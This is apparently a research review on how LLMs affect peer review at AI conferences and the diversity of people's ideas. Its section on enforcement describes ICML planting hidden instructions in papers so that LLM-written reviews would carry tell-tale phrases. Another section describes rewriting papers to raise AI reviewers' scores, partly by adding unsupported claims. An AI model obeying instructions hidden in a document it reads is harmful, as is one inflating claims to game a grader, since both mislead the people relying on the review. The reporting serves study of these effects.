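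At ICLR, the number of different problems each panel found fell slightly, while the number of problems per review hardly changed. This fits better with some reviewers replacing their own points with an LLM's, although the average doesn't show how many did so. If reviewers had kept all their own points and added the LLM's, reviews would have grown longer and panels would have found more problems.

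### What AI reviewers look at and what they skip

LLMs may draw even careful reviewers to the same parts of a paper. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to review papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. Appendices in machine learning papers contain supporting details, such as extra experiments and settings, and reviewers often treat them as optional reading. In the LLMs' reviews of ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the weaknesses concerned the appendix at least in part, compared with 8.4% in human reviews for the 2021 to 2024 conferences.

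The reviews that people submit now also draw more on appendices. In samples of 200 ICLR papers a year, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix rose from 11% for the 2026 conference to nearly 28% for 2027. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the 2027 reviewers wrote soon after the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 had drawn far less on appendices, so the pattern seems to come from newer models.

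An LLM is valuable as one of several reviewers because it reads the appendix, which human reviewers seldom do. But the LLMs almost never criticized a paper's opening pages, where human reviewers often object to the authors' account of what problem they are solving and why it matters. If all reviewers took their criticisms from an LLM, they would examine the statistical details closely but hardly ever ask whether the research was worth doing.

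Other comparisons point to a similar shift in emphasis. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had models from three companies review 300 ICLR papers. The models complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with rival methods, and less often about computing costs. None of the models gave the lowest or highest rating, though human reviewers gave both. Gusev found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, while requests for more statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%.

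The pattern may extend beyond computer science. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM-generated reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* covered a narrower range of topics. Over 30% of reviews there show some AI involvement, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*. When each review covers a narrower range, two reviews have less room to differ, though they may still cover different topics.

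### Reviews and scores that resemble each other

Several studies measure how similar whole reviews are, not which problems they share. *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Gusev cites, found that LLM-generated reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports the same result from an experiment with 60 ICLR papers, in which the mean cosine similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for humans.

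The AI reviews also resembled each other when the papers were unrelated. Similarity across papers was 0.65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Anthropic's Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviewers. Stock questions are one reason. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases of that length in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

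The difference is much smaller in practice. Among the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, those that a detector labelled fully AI-generated had a similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use different models and prompts, and some edit the result, whereas the experiment used one prompt. Some reviews in the second group may also contain LLM text, which would hide part of the difference.

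The similarity of whole reviews is a poor guide to how many criticisms they share. Gusev found that ICLR reviews of the same paper hardly became more similar between 2026 and 2027, even though the number of shared problems rose most in that year.

In the 60-paper experiment, scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Four AI reviewers would therefore be equivalent to at least 1.6 independent reviewers, or more if some of their agreement reflects the papers' real quality.

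Human scores also matched the conference's decisions better. In comparisons of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score about 82% of the time with human reviews and about 71% of the time with AI-generated reviews. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the people who make the decisions may simply agree more with human reviewers.

Authors can also more easily please reviewers who have similar tastes. *Stop Automating Peer Review* describes an experiment in which an LLM received a paper and an AI review of it, then rewrote the paper without new experiments, at a cost of about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most edits were stylistic, with more words such as "robust" and "suggests", but some added interpretations that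 the results did not support. The rewriting also made the papers more alike, and the higher scores give authors a reason to do it.

Defenders of AI reviewing can point out that human reviewers are unreliable too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. *Stop Automating Peer Review* argues that human errors are spread across people with different training and partly cancel out, while errors common to many AI reviewers do not. An author who guesses one human reviewer's preferences gains little with the next, but in the rewriting experiment the same trick worked on models from two companies, which supports the paper's argument.

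How repetitive AI reviewers are also depends on their design. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that assigns different jobs to several LLM agents. One reconstructs the history of the subfield, another searches for comparisons the authors left out, and others question the paper's claims. The researchers generated three reviews of each paper and subtracted their mean similarity from 1, so higher scores mean more variety. Their system scored 0.31, not far below the 0.43 for human reviewers, while LLMs that other teams had trained on past reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02. Since the measure uses embeddings, some of this variety may be in the wording rather than in the problems raised.

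### Training AI reviewers on AI reviews

ICLR publishes its reviews, so LLM-written ones can become training material for later LLMs. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the possible effects of this on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained it on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four successors on different mixtures of these generated reviews and the conference's official ones. All four reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which were in the training data.

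| Generated reviews in the training data | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread of reviews across papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so lower values mean more similar reviews. Ho and colleagues describe the change in the middle column as reviews becoming about 11% more similar, but the distance fell by 11% and the similarity rose only from 0.841 to 0.858. Most of the loss of diversity across papers came with the first third of generated reviews.

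Ratings also varied less. The successor trained only on official reviews gave 33% of papers a 6 and 20% a 3, while the one trained only on generated reviews gave 40% a 6 and 11% a 3. The criticisms from the model trained on generated reviews could also be vaguer. On a paper about generating video, it repeated that the results were "not convincing enough", while the model trained on official reviews named a rival method that the authors should have compared with theirs.

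This result comes from one small model trained on its own output. Companies train large LLMs on many other kinds of text as well, so the effect on a commercial chatbot could be much weaker. Some of the official reviews may have contained LLM text, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

Ho and colleagues tried to restore variety without retraining by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the pattern typical of official reviews. Reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but reviews of the same paper became even more alike. Training on more official reviews worked better. A model already trained on generated reviews lost variety faster if it received more of them in a second round of training. If the second round used only official reviews, the model's reviews of the same paper were about as varied as those of a model never trained on generated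 reviews.

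## Does AI assistance change which papers get accepted?

In a randomized trial that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran with the organizers of ICML 2026, letting reviewers use LLMs for limited purposes had almost no effect on the acceptance rate. The rate was 27.0% when LLMs were banned and 26.5% when some use was allowed. The trial is good evidence about the effect of the policy but weaker evidence about the effect of LLMs, because many reviewers broke the rules.

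### The trial at ICML 2026

Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review.

Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 29% of the main-track papers, and the organizers applied it. Of the other 16,877 papers, the organizers moved a random tenth to the conservative policy and left the rest under the permissive one.

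| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the difference halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

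A paper under the permissive policy could still have reviewers following the conservative one, which blurs the comparison. The organizers therefore also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. On 940 papers with at least one review from each group, the scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. The permissive group's reviews were about 5.5% longer, and area chairs rated them no better.

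### What the trial can show about LLM use

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming feedback or drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. These rates may be too high or too low, because only about 7% of reviewers answered and the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught.

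Among the randomized reviewers, Pangram's detector labelled 48% of reviews human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one. The policy changed how some reviewers worked, but the trial compared two groups that both used LLMs.

Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in LLM use roughly corrects for this. The 95% confidence interval for the score difference extends about 0.07 points either way. In the survey, LLM use was 69 percentage points more common under the permissive policy (91.5% against 22.5%), so using an LLM would change a score by at most 0.07/0.69, or about 0.1 points. The gap was only 13 percentage points by Pangram's labels, which raises the limit to 0.07/0.13, or more than half a point on a six-point scale. Neither limit applies to reviewers who would have left the whole review to an LLM under either policy, since their assigned policy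 did not change what they did.

The trial also did not measure what kinds of papers were accepted. Out of 100 submissions, a conference could accept 5 unusual papers and 22 conventional ones, or 27 conventional ones, and its acceptance rate would be the same. Because the organizers assigned papers at random, researchers could look for a difference in the mix by comparing how varied the accepted papers were under each policy. A single round of reviewing would still not show slower effects, such as authors learning to rewrite their papers to get better scores from AI reviewers.

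### Higher scores for borderline papers

An earlier study without randomization found a larger effect. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Their scores were 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than those of human reviews of the same papers.

To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers took papers with exactly one AI-assisted review and paired each with a similar paper that had none. All but one of the scores had to match. For example, a paper with a 5 and a 6 from human reviewers and an 8 from an AI-assisted one could form a pair with a paper whose three human reviewers gave 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose matching scores averaged between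 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

Reviewers chose whether to use an LLM, however, and those who did may have been more generous even without one. The papers in a pair could also differ in quality despite their matching scores and similar topic.

The ICML trial allows a rough check on the 3.1-point estimate. By Pangram's labels, papers under the permissive policy had about 0.8 more reviews containing LLM text than papers the organizers had moved to the conservative policy. If each of these reviews had added 3.1 points to the chance of acceptance, the permissive policy would have raised the acceptance rate by about 2.6 points. Instead, the rate was half a point lower under the permissive policy, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. An effect as large as the one at ICLR therefore looks unlikely at ICML. But the extra LLM use at ICML may have been mostly polishing, and there is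 little reason to expect polishing to raise scores.

### Do LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers?

If reviewers who use LLMs prefer papers written with LLMs, authors have a reason to adopt the same style. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At first there seemed to be one. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews scored LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher.

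This gap of 0.38 points could come from differences in the quality of the papers. In an invented example, LLM-assisted reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not an LLM helped write them. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and the others gain 0.2. The reviewers would seem to favour LLM-assisted writing even though it doesn't affect their scores.

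Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but gave good papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers were also more common in the weakest group, at 6.2%, than in the strongest, at 2.2%. The researchers judged each paper's quality by one human review, which they left out of the comparison.

When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the apparent favouritism shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. They then split the papers by quality as well and found no statistically significant preference in any group. Each group had only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers, so they could have missed a small preference.

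LLMs reviewing on their own may favor LLM-written papers. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), three LLM reviewers all scored these papers higher than matching human ones. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the LLM paper in 33%. Because these were the most extreme cases, they show that an LLM's preference can be mistaken, but not how often it is.

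Area chairs also use LLMs, and their recommendations carry more weight than a single review. Sharma and colleagues found signs of LLM assistance in 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews. In the 2024 and 2025 data, papers with LLM-assisted meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers in the same area with similar scores. When the researchers had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers, it accepted only 19% of them, while the real area chairs had accepted 47%. So the area chairs do not seem to have simply followed the LLM's verdict.

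### AI feedback and official AI reviews

Conferences have also tried giving reviewers AI feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which half of about 45,000 reviews were randomly selected for automated feedback. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

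About 27% of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Those who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* reports that authors also wrote 48 more words per reply.

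The AI feedback played no direct part in acceptance decisions, although reviewers who received it were more likely to change their scores after the authors replied. The system was not designed to suggest new criticisms. Because each reviewer still decides what to object to, it has less scope to make reviews alike than an LLM that supplies the criticisms. In surveys and interviews reported in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reviewers had mixed feelings about the feedback, with a tension between saving time and concerns about fairness and accountability.

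AAAI, another large AI conference, added a labelled AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which could run code and search the web. It examined each paper in five stages and then criticized its own draft, at a cost of less than $1 per paper. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

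In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor issues. Among committee respondents, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

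These answers suggest that the AI reviews had a modest influence on decisions, but the pilot cannot measure it because every paper received an AI review, leaving no comparison group. The survey was also voluntary. It drew about 1,400 responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

### Does AI-assisted review penalize unusual work?

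None of these studies compared outcomes for unusual and conventional papers, so the evidence is indirect. It gives more reason to worry about AI reviewers working alone than about human reviewers who get some help from an LLM.

AI reviewers have trouble judging why a paper matters. In the AAAI survey, the most common complaint about them was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on papers in which an LLM had planted flaws. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. Better design helps, since a simpler system with a single prompt caught 26% of the significance flaws.

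An unusual paper might do better or worse with an AI reviewer that judges novelty poorly than with human reviewers, depending on the system. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, examined what reviews said about the originality of papers. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of these claims. One AI reviewer, SEA, did so in 83%, and another, DeepReview, in 41%. If a whole conference relied on one system, that system's tendency would affect every paper.

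*PRISM* also shows why it is hard to tell whether such claims are right. Its scoring counts "novel" as supported if a literature search finds no close match, while "not novel" needs a specific earlier paper as proof. An AI reviewer can therefore score well by calling most papers novel. Even a correct "novel" label may not distinguish an original idea from one that nobody has tried because it is obviously bad.

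Another approach is to train or test AI reviewers against human opinions. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares a submission with related work. On 182 ICLR papers, it agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75% of the time. But if human reviewers undervalue unusual ideas, a system that agrees with them more often will undervalue those ideas too.

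There is some indirect evidence that peer review puts unusual papers at a disadvantage. Sharma and colleagues found that among ICLR papers with the same average score, those whose reviewers disagreed more were less likely to be accepted. An unusual paper may well divide its reviewers, which would hurt its chances even if its average score matched that of a more conventional paper. However, the study did not measure how unusual the papers were, and reviewers can also disagree because one of them has spotted a serious error.

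LLMs tend to give scores closer to the middle, which could help or hurt an unusual paper that divides reviewers. Suppose an unusual paper receives scores of 8, 8, 3 and 3, while a conventional one receives 6, 6, 5 and 5. Both average 5.5. If an LLM moves every score halfway towards 6, the unusual paper gets 7, 7, 4.5 and 4.5, and the conventional one gets 6, 6, 5.5 and 5.5. Both now average 5.75, and the unusual paper's scores are less divided. But its two supporters are less enthusiastic, and an area chair may need a strong supporter to justify accepting a risky paper.

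Scores fall in a much narrower range when an LLM writes the review alone. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from 2025, and nearly all its ICLR scores were between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. Real LLM-assisted reviews distinguished good papers from bad ones much better, though not as well as human reviews did.

Newer models also do better, but they still have trouble picking out the best papers. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. None separated the papers chosen for talks, a small group the conference rated highest, from those accepted as posters.

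| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The comparison favored the human reviewers, because the conference used their scores when choosing the talks. Each human figure is also based on averages of several reviewers' scores, which allow finer distinctions than a single LLM score. Still, a conference that relied on these models' scores would have struggled to identify its most exceptional papers, whether or not those were unusual.

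Limited LLM assistance does not seem to narrow the spread of review scores much. In the ICML trial, papers' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.74 under the conservative policy and 0.72 under the permissive one. If LLM-assisted review penalizes unusual work, the cause is more likely to be reviewers who let an LLM form their opinion than those who use it to polish their prose.

Respondents to the ICML survey broadly supported using LLMs to edit text or understand a paper, but far fewer wanted them to assess originality or significance. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which AI reviewers focus on finding errors and support human reviewers instead of imitating them.

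### What conferences allow and what they can enforce

Policies varied widely in August 2026, when Kim and colleagues reviewed them.

| What reviewers may do with an LLM | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Computer vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 |
| Edit their language | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Also get help with background or concepts | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review (language technology) |
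| No specific use banned, but they must disclose it and answer for the result | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 (language models) |

The venues all require reviewers to form their own judgement and take responsibility for what they submit. CHI and other ACM conferences forbid reviewers from giving the paper itself to an LLM, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure.

ICML used hidden instructions to get LLMs to add two phrases to reviews, then searched for those phrases to enforce its ban against some offenders. Organizers checked every suspicious case by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers and rejected 497 of their submissions without further review.

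But the phrases appeared in only about 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy, while 22.5% of survey respondents under that policy admitted using an LLM. Many of them may never have given the LLM the paper's file. Several respondents called the method "already obsolete" because newer models and alert reviewers can avoid it. Text detectors are not an adequate substitute, because they sometimes mistake permitted polishing for generated text.

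Partial bans are even harder to enforce. An area chair can't tell from a review whether the reviewer asked an LLM to explain a theorem, which ICML's permissive policy allowed, or to find the flaw in it, which the policy forbade. Some respondents concluded that only a complete ban makes sense. Others argued that unenforceable rules punish honest reviewers and that conferences should permit most uses and judge reviews by their quality.

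ICLR took the second approach for its 2026 conference. Reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM, but the penalties were for false claims, invented references and other very poor work. Those penalties could include rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Area chairs can check for such faults without knowing whether an LLM wrote the review. They would have more trouble penalizing a review that is accurate but makes the same points as everyone else's, because each criticism in it may be reasonable.

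Conferences could learn more by providing the LLM themselves and recording how reviewers use it. NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment with reviewers who volunteer. It randomly assigns them to work without an LLM, with one they can use freely, or with one that guides them through a set structure. This could separate the effects of different kinds of help better than ICML's trial did, if reviewers in the no-LLM group don't use their own chatbots.

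## Do people produce a narrower range of ideas when they use AI?

In most experiments, people who took ideas or text from an LLM produced work that was more alike than that of people without one. The increase in similarity was usually small, and some ways of using an LLM avoided it. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons of published papers or reviews, because researchers randomly assigned who got an LLM or when.

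### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 professional writers to answer questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with OpenAI's GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on people's ratings. When writing with a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. The writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models supplied roughly a third of the text.

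To compare what the 300 essays argued, Padmakumar and He had another LLM reduce each one to about seven key points. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same topic. The average was 0.154 for essays written without an LLM, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase was statistically significant. The share of distinct key points also fell by 3 to 6 percentage points with InstructGPT, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a duplicate. The two models supplied similar amounts of text, so InstructGPT's training on ratings probably caused the difference.

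In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to AI ideas could improve individual writers' stories while making the group's stories more alike. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence starting idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, defined as potential as a published book, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

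Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are modest, but larger than they look, because the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found the same split on creative tasks in 2024. People using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more similar (recounted in Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, 2026). Anderson and colleagues attributed this to ChatGPT proposing similar ideas to different users.

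In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which participants thought of gifts, toys or new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT, and each submitted one idea. The most striking example comes from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to HR Dive, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with one another, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas of people without ChatGPT were all different. Ideas were less varied with ChatGPT across five experiments, but the toy task is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect, because a brick and a fan leave little room for variety in what an LLM suggests.

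### Newer models and pooled results

The essay result has held up with much newer models. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) gave writers no assistant, one assistant (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6) or both. The assistants commented on drafts in at most 50 words and offered suggestions instead of finished text. Among the 247 people whose essays were usable, the mean cosine similarity between key points was 0.735 without an assistant and 0.748 with one, a statistically significant but very small difference. Essay quality rose by a third of a point on a five-point scale, according to an LLM grader whose scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

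Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, pooled five sets of ideas from four studies, including their own. They compared ideas from LLMs with ideas from people, not people who used AI with people who didn't. The LLMs' ideas were more alike in every set, with a pooled difference in cosine similarity of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The difference ranged from 0.02 for GPT-3's uses for everyday objects to more than 0.2 for some of GPT-4's business ideas.

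The LLMs generated these ideas themselves, and people did little more than write the prompts, although one of the study's tables labels the results "AI-aided". Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how people and AI interact to generate ideas. The 0.09 difference therefore doesn't estimate how much an assistant narrows people's own ideas. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the comparable difference was 0.013, though the tasks and embedding models also differed.

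Another problem is that embeddings pick up style as well as content, but the pooled study helps separate the two. Terwiesch and colleagues had an LLM rephrase 200 product ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4 in a similar style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in similarity between the two groups remained, so most of the narrowing in that set was in the products proposed and not in how they were described.

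### How better ideas for each person lead to fewer ideas overall

The usual explanation is that people who ask an LLM about the same task receive similar suggestions and anchor on them, meaning that they start from a suggestion and don't move far from it. On this account, each person elaborates on a suggestion and produces something better than they would have alone, but the results are similar because the starting points were similar.

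LLMs tend to give different users similar suggestions because the suggestions "all come from the same underlying distribution", as Meincke puts it in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Doshi and Hauser compared each story in their experiment with an idea from GPT-4. Stories by people who had access to AI ideas were about 5% more similar to the AI idea than stories by people who never saw one. Nobody had to use the idea, but most writers who requested one evidently kept some of it.

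Padmakumar and He's results complicate this explanation. The sentences that writers produced themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as without it, and the loss of variety came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT supplied. The writers seem to have accepted similar passages rather than started thinking alike. If that is typical, the narrowing might stop when people stop pasting in AI text. However, Doshi and Hauser found narrowing even though their writers received only a starting idea from the AI and wrote the stories themselves.

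The effect of an LLM on the range of ideas depends on how many people accept its suggestions. Suppose there are 20 plausible explanations for winter deaths in honeybee colonies, and each researcher working alone is equally likely to choose any of them. Two researchers would then choose the same one 5% of the time. If some researchers instead adopt an LLM's suggestion, the LLM might suggest one of only four of these explanations, each with equal probability, or it might draw on 20 others that none of the researchers would have thought of.

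| Researchers who adopt the LLM's suggestion | Chance that two match, if it suggests 4 familiar explanations | Chance that two match, if it suggests 20 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| All | 25% | 5% |

When an LLM suggests familiar ideas, occasional use reduces diversity only a little, because two researchers become more likely to have the same idea only if both adopt a suggestion. The loss grows quickly as more researchers adopt them. If the suggestions are new and varied, the group's ideas become more diverse, most of all when only half of the researchers adopt them. Whether AI narrows a group's ideas therefore depends on how its suggestions compare with what people would have thought of otherwise, and experiments could reasonably find either result.

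Sourati and colleagues expect LLMs to narrow people's ideas over the long run. They argue that LLMs pull users towards the perspectives of Western, liberal, wealthy and highly educated men, which are overrepresented in the training data. People's LLM-influenced writing then becomes training data for later models, which reinforces the pull. They also explain why LLMs might have a stronger effect than textbooks or search engines, which have long exposed people to the same material. A student has to absorb and adapt a textbook's method before using it, while an LLM supplies the finished reasoning. They base their argument on many kinds of studies, but the experiments described here are too short to test it. The variety in what Padmakumar and He's writers wrote themselves did not change, which is slight evidence against a rapid effect on thinking but does not show what years of use would do.

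### When exposure to AI ideas increases variety

One of the largest experiments found that AI examples can make people's ideas more varied, the opposite of what the early experiments found. For *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries, many through websites for creative professionals and technology enthusiasts. Each volunteer saw example uses for an object such as a tyre or a shoe and then proposed a new one. The examples came from earlier participants, ChatGPT-3.5 or both. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, and the variety grew faster as the experiment went on. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. An automated scorer rated the individual ideas no more creative in either case.

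The comparison group helps explain this result. Participants who saw no AI ideas still saw the latest ideas from people before them, so they also had shared suggestions to anchor on. The experiment compared AI suggestions with human ones, whereas the early experiments compared AI suggestions with none. A group whose members see only one another's ideas may start repeating the same ideas, and ideas from outside can help it stop. This comparison is more realistic for scientists in one respect, because they also read their colleagues' work.

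Participants could also ignore the examples, and nobody asked them to work with an LLM. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure. It is more like coming across AI-written ideas online than asking a chatbot for help. There was tentative evidence that people relied more on AI ideas when the task was hard and they knew the ideas came from AI. If so, people might copy more when working on difficult research questions than when listing uses for a shoe.

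### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

How the LLM helps also matters. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in the UK for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Participants worked either alone or with a version of GPT-4.1 that acted as an ordinary chatbot, rewrote their idea, suggested alternatives and improvements, or asked questions. The version that asked questions first offered facts and analogies to prompt new ideas, then asked the user to work out the details of the idea they chose. Four employees of a car manufacturer rated the ideas.

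| Help from the LLM | Idea quality | Variety within the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 |

Ideas were best but least varied when the LLM rewrote them. Variety here is the average distance between an idea's embedding and the centre of the other ideas in its group. Questions from the LLM improved quality about two-thirds as much as rewriting did, without reducing variety. In a sample of 20 conversations of each kind, 90% of people whose idea the LLM had rewritten accepted the rewrite without developing it further, while everyone who was asked questions added something substantial. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the LLM mentioned that the cameras could see in the dark, the idea became a system for spotting threats to personal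 safety.

Maier and colleagues also report that questions made people's refined ideas more varied than their initial ones, while rewriting and suggestions made them less varied. But this comparison measures variety by how far the refined ideas lie from the centre of the initial ideas. If everyone had moved to the same new idea, far from that centre, their ideas would count as more varied despite being identical. The figures in the table compare the final ideas with one another, so they are better evidence that questions preserve variety.

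A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, only partly supports the finding. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite, but not clearly more varied than several rounds of rewriting. The ordinary chatbot led to more variety than the question version, by about half a standard deviation. But it did not improve quality in either experiment, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some of its users strayed from the task, which would make their ideas more varied without making them useful.

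Everyone in the rewriting group wrote down their own idea before the LLM received it. Meincke recommends starting with human ideas to keep variety, but here this was not enough. A ten-word idea left the LLM plenty of room to fill in the rest in its usual way.

### Can a better prompt prevent narrowing?

Inoshita and colleagues tested prompts without human participants. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 existing student essays with three different prompts, then had GPT-5 score the structure of each version. The first prompt was simply to improve the essay, and the second was to rewrite it in the LLM's own way. The third was to strengthen the argument, include counterarguments and link paragraphs better, while keeping the student's perspective.

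The variance in the essays' scores for depth of argument fell by about half after revision with the first two prompts, but rose by 89% with the third. The variance in scores for how well the essays held together fell by 68% to 78% with all three prompts, because the LLM brought weak and strong essays to almost the same level. The number of viewpoints in an essay varied more after revision with any of the prompts.

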